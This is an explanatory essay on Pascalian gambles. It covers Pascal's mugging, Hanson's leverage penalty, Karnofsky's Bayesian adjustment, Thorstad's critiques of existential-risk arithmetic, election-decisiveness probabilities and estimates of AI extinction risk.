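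## Probabilities with little evidence behind them

The devil who trades in years of life states the exact odds of every ticket, but most people who offer a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can't, so the listener has to estimate the probability. A *Pascalian gamble* is a choice whose appeal depends on a tiny, poorly supported probability of an enormous payoff. The name comes from Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that any chance of eternal happiness in heaven is worth the trouble of believing in God.

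### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet. The mugger first promises to return the next day with more money. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times what he hands over at perhaps one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger has that much money and finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

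The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) to the man having them and keeping any promise, however extravagant. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he has committed himself to maximising expected value.

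Pascal loses because he names a single probability for every promise. He could have lowered it as the promise grew, as he did with the money. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which gave the problem its name, explains why this defence is harder than it looks. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. Each added arrow repeats the operation before it:

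- 3↑3 is 3³, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes.

Yudkowsky imagines a listener who uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. This method halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every bit added to the shortest computer program that describes it, so twenty extra bits make the hypothesis about a million times less likely. The penalty is less strict than it seems because a very short program can define a very large number.

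Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the mugger's powers, which gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If he threatens a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), the expected loss is only 10⁻²⁰¹ lives. Now suppose he threatens a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, and that this adds 100 bits to the description. The probability falls to about 10⁻³³¹, but the expected loss is 10 to the power of a googol minus 331, which is still practically a googolplex. To offset the larger number of lives, the description would need more bits than the observable universe has atoms.

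For this reason Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, considers Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days too few to show the real problem. He would readily put the chance that a stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. He also points out that the problem arises even without a mugger. If you add up the expected value of an action over all possible hypotheses, the terms keep growing, so the sum never converges.

Some readers replied that refusing to pay might save just as many people as paying, so the two possibilities cancel, as they do for the dropped pencil. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly. The mugger's words are at least slight evidence that he will do as he says, and with so many lives at stake, the slightest imbalance determines the choice. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) nevertheless defends a "many muggers" reply, which follows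 the old objection to Pascal's Wager that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish believers. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), which continues Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. This protects him from some muggings but not all.

### A penalty for claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people it would put in someone's power. If one person's choice decides the fate of N others, people without that power outnumber the person who has it by N to one. Before looking at any evidence, people should therefore put their own chance of having such power at about 1/N. The expected number of lives saved by paying the mugger is then about N × 1/N = 1, however large a number he names.

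Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty* and describes an awkward consequence. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the listener gives his claim a probability of one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky. The listener must still disbelieve him, because the claim would become credible only with evidence a googolplex times more likely if it were true than if it were false. No experience is that strong, because the chance that a rearrangement of the listener's neurons produced a false experience is always greater than one in a googolplex. For the same reason, a physicist would have to reject simple equations that fit all the telescope data if they implied that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

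The objection is much weaker for stakes that fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the 100 billion humans who have ever lived could decide the fate of 10⁸⁰ future centuries of life. Under the penalty, this has a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, as much as 226 coin tosses provide. The eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second, and looking around a room is strong evidence of being an early human, unless later civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of their ancestors. The penalty therefore stops the mugger but still leaves it believable that people alive today could affect a very large future.

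Even with a googolplex lives at stake, seeing the sky tear open can change the listener's decision. Suppose the sight is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest. The probability rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N, and the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion. Paying five dollars is then well worth it, even though the listener remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this combination suspicious and thinks that someone who really saw the sky open should conclude that the original probability was a mistake.

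The leverage penalty also can't replace the complexity penalty. If every possible number of lives N had a probability of exactly 1/N, each would add one life to the expected total, making the total infinite. Yudkowsky thinks the two penalties together would give a finite sum, but in 2013 he still called the problem open.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that people should combine any estimate of how much good an action will do with what they already know about how much good such actions usually do. He argues that rougher estimates should count for less.

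To calculate a beer's rating, the website BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 stars, to the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets a rating of 3.97, and one with a hundred gets 4.88.

For charities, Karnofsky uses a *prior*, the range of values someone expects before seeing the estimate. He assumes that the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an estimate says that an action is worth X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' theorem averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one over the square of its standard deviation. The weights are 1 and 1/s², so the result is:

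Adjusted value = X / (s² + 1)

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Karnofsky sets the error equal to the estimate because the mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. The last three rows show that, for such claims, the larger the estimate, the lower the adjusted value. Most people would make a much smaller adjustment. Someone who thought an estimate of 1,000 had a 99.99% chance of being completely wrong would still value the action at 0.1, a hundred times Karnofsky's figure.

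An adjustment is necessary even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 charities are all worth 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.5, and a donor who trusts it will be disappointed, a problem known as the *optimizer's curse*. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's method as a proposed remedy. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains that the curse is worst for speculative projects because their estimates contain the largest errors.

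### How much depends on the thin tail

Karnofsky's figure of 0.001 comes almost entirely from the thin tail of the normal prior, which makes a true value of 1,000 about 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times less likely than a value of 0. The estimate barely changes those odds. Because its error is 1,000, it is only 1.65 times as likely to appear if the true value is 1,000 as if it is 0.

Almost nobody would rule out a slightly different prior, in which one action in 10,000 really is worth 1,000 and the rest follow the normal distribution. With this prior, the same rough estimate raises the chance that this action is worth 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 to 1.65 in 10,000. The adjusted value is then about 0.166 instead of 0.001, an increase of more than 150-fold.

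*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013) uses a thought experiment to show how extreme Karnofsky's normal prior is. A magic coin always lands heads if a charity's enormous claims are true, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads. Forty heads in a row favour the claims by about a trillion to one, so someone undecided at that point must have started with a probability of about one in a trillion. Someone with Karnofsky's prior would need more than 700,000 heads to take a value of 1,000 seriously.

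The same essay reports two objections from the researcher Carl Shulman. The first is that a normal prior gives a charity about one chance in hundreds of billions of being seven standard deviations above the median, yet vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. The second is that if humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and prosperous future, protecting that future must be immensely valuable, as asteroid tracking has been. A prior that rules out such valuable charities therefore implies that humanity is almost certainly doomed, which no one can learn from the usual results of donations.

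Karnofsky replied that all models simplify and that the main question is whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If it falls more slowly, the largest claims dominate and the mugger's argument succeeds. But the probability can fall faster than X rises and still be high enough for evidence to support large claims. In the essay's example, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger impact is 100 times as valuable but 1,000 times as rare, so evidence ten times as strong would make the two claims equal in expected value.

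Karnofsky accepts that his adjustment doesn't defeat the case for existential risk charities in general. It does show that a large claimed benefit can't make up for a lack of evidence, as long as the prior has a fairly thin tail. Deciding how thin the tail should be is hard, and his formula doesn't determine it.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

People can also err in the opposite direction, by insisting that no bold claim deserves a very low probability. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the case for longtermism depends on unproven claims, such as the *time of perils* hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Another philosopher, Richard Chappell, replied that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. If there is a 1% chance that success would secure 10³⁰ future lives, success would still secure 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

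In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) calls this reply a gambit because it assigns a substantial probability to a claim without much new evidence. Anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes. Thorstad's example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can have a 1% chance each, so most such inventions must have very low probabilities.

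The time of perils is more plausible than that, but the versions behind the largest estimates of value combine several claims:

1. The risk this century is very high, perhaps 10–20%.
2. It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
3. The risk per century will drop by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.
4. It will stay that low for a million or even a billion years.

Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that all four together deserve anything close to 1%, or even 10⁻⁵.

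He also warns that each use of the gambit lowers the overall probability. Someone might use it for the time of perils, then for the size of the future population, then for the moral theory on which future people count. If each claim has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the probability that eight such claims are all true is 10⁻¹⁶. That is below even Monton's threshold for ignoring an outcome, one in 2 quadrillion, so people who reject fanaticism could ignore it.

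Chappell responded that the 1% was only an illustration. He was objecting to Thorstad's earlier inference that a hypothesis can be set aside because the evidence for it is "inconclusive". Chappell is right, since a hypothesis that is probably false can still dominate an expected value. But his point doesn't show that the probability is as high as 1%, and anyone who starts from a much lower figure can still reasonably demand evidence, as Thorstad does.

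### Very low probabilities in large systems

In From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, Brian Chau argues that very low probabilities are often reasonable. He criticizes the habit of assuming that because something unusual has happened before, something vastly bigger must have at least a 1% or 5% chance. Chau says that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1. The chance that twenty fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for forty coins it is less than one in a trillion.

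Chau's more advanced example is a network whose points are linked at random. In a large network of this kind, a path that visits every point exactly once almost never exists below a certain density of links, and almost always exists above it. He also argues from history that past scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed down long before they produced anything like superintelligence.

The probability in the coin example is tiny because many independent things must all happen, and a catastrophe may not require that. The network example is as much a reason for worry as for comfort. Someone who knows that a system is either almost certain to be safe or almost certain to fail, and gives a 10% chance that it is past the threshold, should put the chance of failure at about 10%. The historical record is too short to support a tiny probability. Even ten revolutions without a catastrophe would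 be compatible with a 26% chance of one in the next, by the exact version of the rule of three.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda objects that the person reasoning about a system can be mistaken, however large the system is. Nanda is a firm atheist, but would not put the chance of changing his mind after long thought as low as 10⁻²⁰. Chau answers that only contrary evidence or a definite flaw should overturn a well-supported pattern. This is a fair rule for judging what is most likely, but the chance of an undiscovered flaw still matters when the claimed probability is tiny.

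### The case against overconfidence

Very small probabilities are hard to justify. The journalist Dylan Matthews once suggested that a $1,000 donation might cut the risk from AI by 10⁻¹⁷ or by only 10⁻⁶⁶, and that nobody could tell which. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replies with a story about a researcher who, within moments, is caught by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb. He has also won the lottery twice in a row, and a newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gives about 10⁻⁶⁵, so a probability of 10⁻⁶⁶ would make the donation's success ten times less likely than all of them happening together.

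Other critics wanted to put the risk from AI at one in a million or less. Slate Star Codex answers that nearly everyone is badly overconfident. One test of a one-in-N estimate, which the mugger uses in *Pascal's Muggle*, is whether a person could make N statements with equal confidence and be wrong only about once. Few people could do that with a million judgements about new technologies.

The test seems too strict, since it would also rule out a tiny probability for the time of carols. Yudkowsky answers that being fallible can't raise the probability of every statement, because the probabilities of incompatible statements would then add up to more than 1. In a lottery with 13,983,816 possible tickets, someone can say of each ticket in turn that it will lose and be wrong only once. The time of carols is like one of those tickets because it is an arbitrary choice from a huge number of similar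 inventions, unlike a hypothesis that people reached by studying the subject.

Thorstad can therefore justifiably assign an extremely low probability to the carols, but needs a strong argument to assign a probability of, say, 10⁻¹⁵ to the time of perils. Even with such an argument, if there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it fails, and the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true in that case, the overall probability rises to about 10⁻⁵. The same correction applies to any tiny probability derived from Chau's models.

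### Whether weak support should change the number

Lewis (2023) argues in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" that a risk of one in a million or more should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging, because people routinely act on such risks. Chappell agrees but thinks the main issue is how robustly a probability is supported, rather than its size. He proposes that a tiny probability is Pascalian when it is more or less made up and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. If good astronomical data showed that a new tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would accept the resulting expected value. He would do the same for a vote in an enormous election.

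This criterion fits the clear cases without setting a fixed threshold. The mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ is a guess, while the 10⁻³⁹ error bound of a primality test has been proved. But probabilities can be more or less well supported, and calling one Pascalian doesn't determine how much weight to give it. Chappell uses Karnofsky's adjustment for that, and so still has to decide how thin the prior's tail should be.

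Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, which can justify rounding it down to zero. However, averaging the values the evidence leaves open gives a number above zero, as it does for the forecaster who can't choose between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶.

Lewis replied to Chappell that the probability itself should reflect weak support. Someone who finds the case for AI risk outlandish might cut the usual estimates by several orders of magnitude, but should then act on the lower figure. This avoids counting the same doubt twice, once in the probability and again by calling the result Pascalian. The approach works only if the cut is large enough. A fixed cut, even to a millionth, can't offset a promise that a mugger is free to multiply by a billion. When a claim's stakes have no natural limit,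 the discount has to grow with them, as it does under Hanson's penalty.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* holds that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action, even if the final probability is the same. It therefore rejects adjusting a probability and then simply acting on it. One good reason to hesitate is that weakly supported numbers are easier to improve. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would be worth $2 trillion if it succeeded. If solid data put the chance of success at one in a million, the expected gain from going ahead is $1 million after costs.

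Now suppose the one in a million is an average of guesses. There is a 1% chance that the project's chance of success is one in 10,000, and a 99% chance that it can't work at all. Going ahead immediately still has an expected gain of $1 million. But if a $100,000 study could show whether the project can work, the donor could fund it only if it had a chance of working. The expected gain would then be 0.01 × ($200 million − $1 million) − $0.1 million, or $1.89 million. The weak evidence makes the study worth doing first, even if the donor doesn't lower the probability any further. If no study is possible and the decision can't wait, the two projects have the same expected value.

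## Whether existential risk reduction depends on tiny probabilities

The donor who might pay for that study has one probability to consider, the chance that the project will work. Someone deciding whether to work on existential risk has three: the chance of the catastrophe, how much everyone working to prevent it lowers that chance, and how much one more person would lower it. A critic who calls such work a Pascalian gamble could mean any of these, and the chance of the catastrophe can easily be a million times the reduction from one more person.

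### The risk, the field and the person

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill everyone has a 1% chance of happening in the next few decades, and 10,000 people spend their careers trying to prevent it. Together they lower the risk from 1% to 0.99%. The table shows each probability multiplied by the 8 billion people now living.

| Quantity | Probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | 1 in 100 | 80 million lost |
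| The whole field's reduction | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 saved |
| One person's share | 1 in 100 million | 80 saved |

The 80 lives include nobody born later, so this result doesn't depend on how much future generations count. It does assume that the catastrophe would come soon, because a disaster in 2100 would mostly kill people who are not yet alive.

Saving 80 lives is a lot for one career, but a generous donor can save as many. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate in *The case for strong longtermism* that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so someone who gave $8,000 a year for 40 years would also save 80 people. The safety worker's result depends on the size of the risk. If the field still removed a hundredth of the risk, each worker's share would be worth 800 lives at a 10% chance of catastrophe and 0.008 lives at a one-in-a-million chance.

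### A government's calculation

Governments can pay for a whole field's work, so the second row matters more to them than the third. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, work out whether the United States should do so, using the cost-benefit method that its agencies apply to road safety:

1. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for this century of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. This gives about a 17% chance that one of them kills at least 5 billion people, or 1.85% per decade.
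2. They propose measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. These would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they assume, lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
3. At least five in every nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
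4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. The argument doesn't depend on counting future generations or on a tiny probability, since 0.1 percentage points is one in 1,000.

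The second step is the weak one. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to accept that, in a large set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They think five in 1,000 is more likely, but both figures are judgements rather than measurements. If the true number were one in 10,000, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion and the programme as a whole would fail the test.

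### Bostrom's figure and Barak's objection

The expected number of lives saved is much larger when it includes everyone who might live later. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years. With lifespans of a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. One person's share in the first example is also 10⁻⁸, but it saves only 80 lives in expectation because that example counts only people alive now.

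Bostrom's best-known claim assumes a far larger future. He wrote that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ and a gain of 10²⁰ lives, so the future must hold about 10⁴⁰ lives in expectation. The claim describes how much might be at stake, and accepting it doesn't require anyone to believe that their own work reduces the risk by as little as 10⁻²⁰.

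Estimates of the expected number of future people depend almost entirely on the largest population that anyone considers possible. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 0.01% chance of humanity filling the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total, while a 50% chance of humanity having no future only halves it. They acknowledge that their case may require a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

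Boaz Barak objects on moral as well as mathematical grounds. He can't justify sacrificing living people for "abstract probabilities". He cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that $100 spent on AI safety saves a trillion lives in expectation, far more than the same money spent on malaria nets. He fears that people could use such calculations to excuse any harm to the living. He also thinks people should care less about beings so distant that nobody can observe them.

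A reader asked Barak whether people on Jupiter would matter less, and pointed out that setting any highway speed limit means trading lives against probabilities. Donating to buy malaria nets also involves probabilities. At $4,000 per life, a $100 donation has about a one-in-40 chance of saving someone, and the donor never learns who that is. Unlike with existential risk, however, researchers can count deaths with and without the nets.

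The objection applies most strongly to a government that took Bostrom's figure literally. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies that reduced risk by a minuscule amount, and that voters would rightly reject this. The objection hardly applies to the 80 lives in the first example, because those people are alive. Barak himself wants more preparation for near-term dangers. He says that if humanity faces a real chance of destruction soon, it makes no difference whether extinction is twice as bad as the death of half the world or "a zillion times" worse.

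### Thorstad's three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people matter as much as present people, but disputes the calculations of how valuable it is to reduce existential risk.

The first mistake is to treat the risk over all of history as if people today could control it. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving that long is (1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. For this chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, r must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6, a small slip). Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so reducing the risk over all of history by even 10⁻⁸ would require cutting the risk in every century to about 1/100,000 of that level.

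The second mistake is to ignore the other dangers that humanity would face after escaping one. If the risk stays at r per century, the expected number of later centuries is:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is only four centuries, so Bostrom's assumption of a billion people per century gives 4 billion future lives instead of 10¹⁶. The last column of the table shows the value of lowering this century's risk alone by 10⁻⁸, counting both this century's billion lives and the later ones.

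| Risk in each century | Expected later centuries | Expected later lives | Value of a 10⁻⁸ reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 × 10⁹ | 50 lives |
| 1% | 99 | 10¹¹ | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10¹² | 10,000 lives |
| None for a billion years | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 100 million lives |

A high risk therefore makes the future worth less, but it also gives safety workers more risk to remove, and the two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose each century has 8 billion lives and 10,000 workers together remove a hundredth of this century's risk. Each worker then saves 8,000 lives in expectation, whether the risk per century is 1% or 20%. Of those 8,000 people, 80 are alive today if the risk is 1%, and 1,600 if it is 20%. Someone who expects the risk to stay high therefore has little need to appeal to distant generations to justify the work.

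Thorstad applies the correction to a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would lower the risk of biological extinction by a hundredth. In one version of the estimate, each year of life saved costs $18 to $50. The cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000 with a background risk of 20% per century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 if the programme lowers the risk only in this century. Many governments pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so some might still fund the programme, but the best global health charities can save one for about $100.

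The third mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. If they settle at 1.66 children per woman, one projection implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Reducing existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would then save at most about 300 future lives in expectation. But a projection over many centuries could easily be wrong.

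Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that these corrections reduce the value of preventing extinction too little to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever make itself almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that it would last long enough to do so. Together, these make preventing extinction now 100 times less valuable, but an estimate that starts from Bostrom's 10⁵² lives would still be 10⁵⁰.

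A modest version of this reply is sound. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 1% per century and a 10% chance that it soon falls to one in 100,000. The expected number of centuries, counting this one, is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100,000, or about 10,000. That is a hundred times the number expected if the risk were certain to stay at 1%, and it depends on a 10% chance, which is not tiny. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another response to Thorstad, similarly complains that academic critics pay too little attention to the chance that their own model is wrong.

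The full version of the argument requires readers to accept much more. Bentham's Bulldog multiplies 10⁵² lives by a 0.01% chance that the number is right, and ends by arguing that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value infinite. Readers who reject fanaticism have no reason to agree. One commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* also pointed out that every other action has some chance of infinite value too, so every option has the same infinite expected value and the calculation can't rank them.

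### Ordinary precautions

Lewis holds that risks of one in a million or more should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging, and bases this threshold on what safety engineers already do. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Yet airliners have at least two engines, and pilots practise engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, but inspectors still check them. Astronomers track asteroids even though the chance that one large enough to end humanity will hit in a given century is between one in a million and one in 10 million.

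Lewis concedes that society may spend too much on some of these precautions. If so, the problem is that their costs exceed their benefits, not that the probabilities are too small to matter.

The examples seem reasonable largely because the precautions take so little time. Suppose a two-minute pilot's briefing lowers the chance of a fatal crash by one in 10 million on a flight with 150 people aboard. On average it saves 0.000015 lives, which is worth about $180 at $11.8 million per life, the Department of Transportation's main figure. That is a good use of two minutes. A career takes far more time, so it has to achieve far more to be worthwhile. Airlines also make about 100,000 flights a day, so they have a record of whether their precautions work.

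In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) turns the same practice into a rule that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude upper limit for AI that threatens the species, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights. But human extinction would kill billions of people, so its probability would have to be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to match the expected loss from a plane accident that kills 200. The rule therefore sets no probability below which a danger can be ignored however bad it would be. Price concedes that Pascal's mugging is a fair objection to the rule in general, and relies on experts to decide which dangers are credible.

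### One vote in a presidential election

In the first example, one person's share of 10⁻⁸ is a hundred times below Lewis's line. Voting is a better comparison. A single vote decides an American presidential election only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) calculated this chance from state polls a week before the 2008 election. It was about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and averaged one in 60 million across the country.

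The Monkey Cage (2016) explains why such a vote can still be worthwhile. If the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million people by the equivalent of $100, the total benefit is $30 billion. One vote is then worth $500 to the country at the average chance of deciding the election, and $3,000 in the four states where that chance was highest. The voter personally gains almost nothing, so the argument works only for people who vote to benefit others.

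Some writers have put the chance of a decisive vote as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *on the probability of being decisive* (2012) contrasts formulas that start from assumptions with Gelman's estimates from data. A simple formula based on assumptions might have 100 million voters choose independently, each with exactly a 51% chance of choosing the favourite. The chance of a tie is then around 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. But nobody knows the 51% exactly, and voters react to the same news. If the favourite's total is equally likely to be anything from 48 to 54 million, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 6 million. The first answer is absurdly small because it assumes that voters are independent and that the model is certainly right.

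*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) presents a lower limit on that probability, which Toby Ord proved by assuming that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. According to one reader of the post, the chance of a decisive vote is at least about twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. With 100 million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, that is one in 250 million. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to decide the election, but the result affects more people, so the expected benefit of voting stays about the same.

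The limit applies only to elections with a single count, and it becomes very low when the result is a foregone conclusion. About 20 million people vote in California, and Gelman puts the chance of a tie there far below one in 20 million. Another reader imagined learning that foreign agents had already rigged the voting machines, in which case the chance would be zero, whatever the theorem implied for an honest election.

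A single vote can affect the outcome of an election even if close results go to recounts. Suppose a recount settles any result within 1,000 votes, and a candidate's chance of winning it rises steadily from 0 to 1 across that range. Each extra vote in the range then raises that chance by only 1 in 2,000, but the election is about 2,000 times as likely to land in the range as on an exact tie. A vote's overall chance of changing the outcome is therefore about the same as it would be without recounts. Similarly, a safety researcher can lower a risk even if their work never visibly saves the world.

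### The next asteroid operator

Dividing a field's achievement equally can mislead, as Kosonen's example of asteroid defences shows. Suppose again that each launch has an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid. An additional launch makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail.

| Other operators who launch | Chance that one more makes the difference | Expected lives saved |
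|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| 1 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,900 |
| 10 million | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.4 |

If the credit were divided equally among ten million launches, each would get about 800 lives, two thousand times what the last launch adds. Someone choosing a career should therefore ask what the field would achieve without them. The 80 lives in the first example are an average, and a newcomer to a crowded field could add much less.

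People who maximise expected value can use this table directly and launch whenever the lives saved justify the cost. Kosonen suggests that people who ignore small chances should consider the whole group's chance of success. A reader of an online *Summary* objected that an individual cannot choose the group's chance, and that a utilitarian compares the results of the options available to them, which do not include what everyone could do together.

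### Untested models and work that backfires

Forecasters can check election models against results every few years, but nobody can check an estimate of how much a safety project lowers the risk of extinction in this way. The chance that a vote is decisive may be one in 10 million or one in 60 million, whereas a safety researcher's chance of making the difference could be thousands of times higher or lower than the researcher thinks.

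Safety work can also increase the danger, whereas a vote for one candidate never counts for the other. For example, scientists modify pathogens to make them spread more easily or resist treatment, and Shulman and Thornley note that pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times. They also report that experts disagree about the likely effects of their own proposals for reducing nuclear risk. Suppose a career has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected value is 16 lives, compared with 80 if it were certain to lower the risk. At even odds the expected value is zero, however large the stakes. Voters face some of the same doubt because they can be wrong about which candidate is better, but they risk only an hour or two of their time.

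### Estimates of the risk from AI

Most people who work on AI safety believe that the first of the three quantities is large. Thing of Things asked some of them for the chance that humanity goes extinct within ten years, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. None said that the chance was tiny but the stakes were enormous. Its own guess is about 1%, and it warns that the people who take jobs in the field are the ones who find the danger convincing.

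Estimates from outside the field are lower, but still far from tiny. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. They add that answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is among the lowest well-known figures.

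Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and urged attention to the harms that AI already causes. Price answers that wrongly dismissing such a danger would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously, so those who dismiss it need the stronger evidence. A commenter on Thing of Things doubts that AI could cause extinction, arguing that the infrastructure it needs would break down long before it could kill the last human.

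If the risk is anywhere near 1%, it is above every historical threshold for ignoring an outcome, and an estimate accurate to one power of ten, which is Barak's limit, is enough to distinguish it from one in a million. Price concludes that Pascal's mugging is beside the point for AI. Another commenter on Thing of Things, who works in AI safety and sympathises with the article, suggests a better version of the charge, that one person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even when the risk is not. With a 10% risk, one share in the first example is still one in 10 million. No one could observe a change that small, so Barak's complaint about measurement fully applies. The share also does worse than a vote on Chappell's test of how well the evidence supports a probability.

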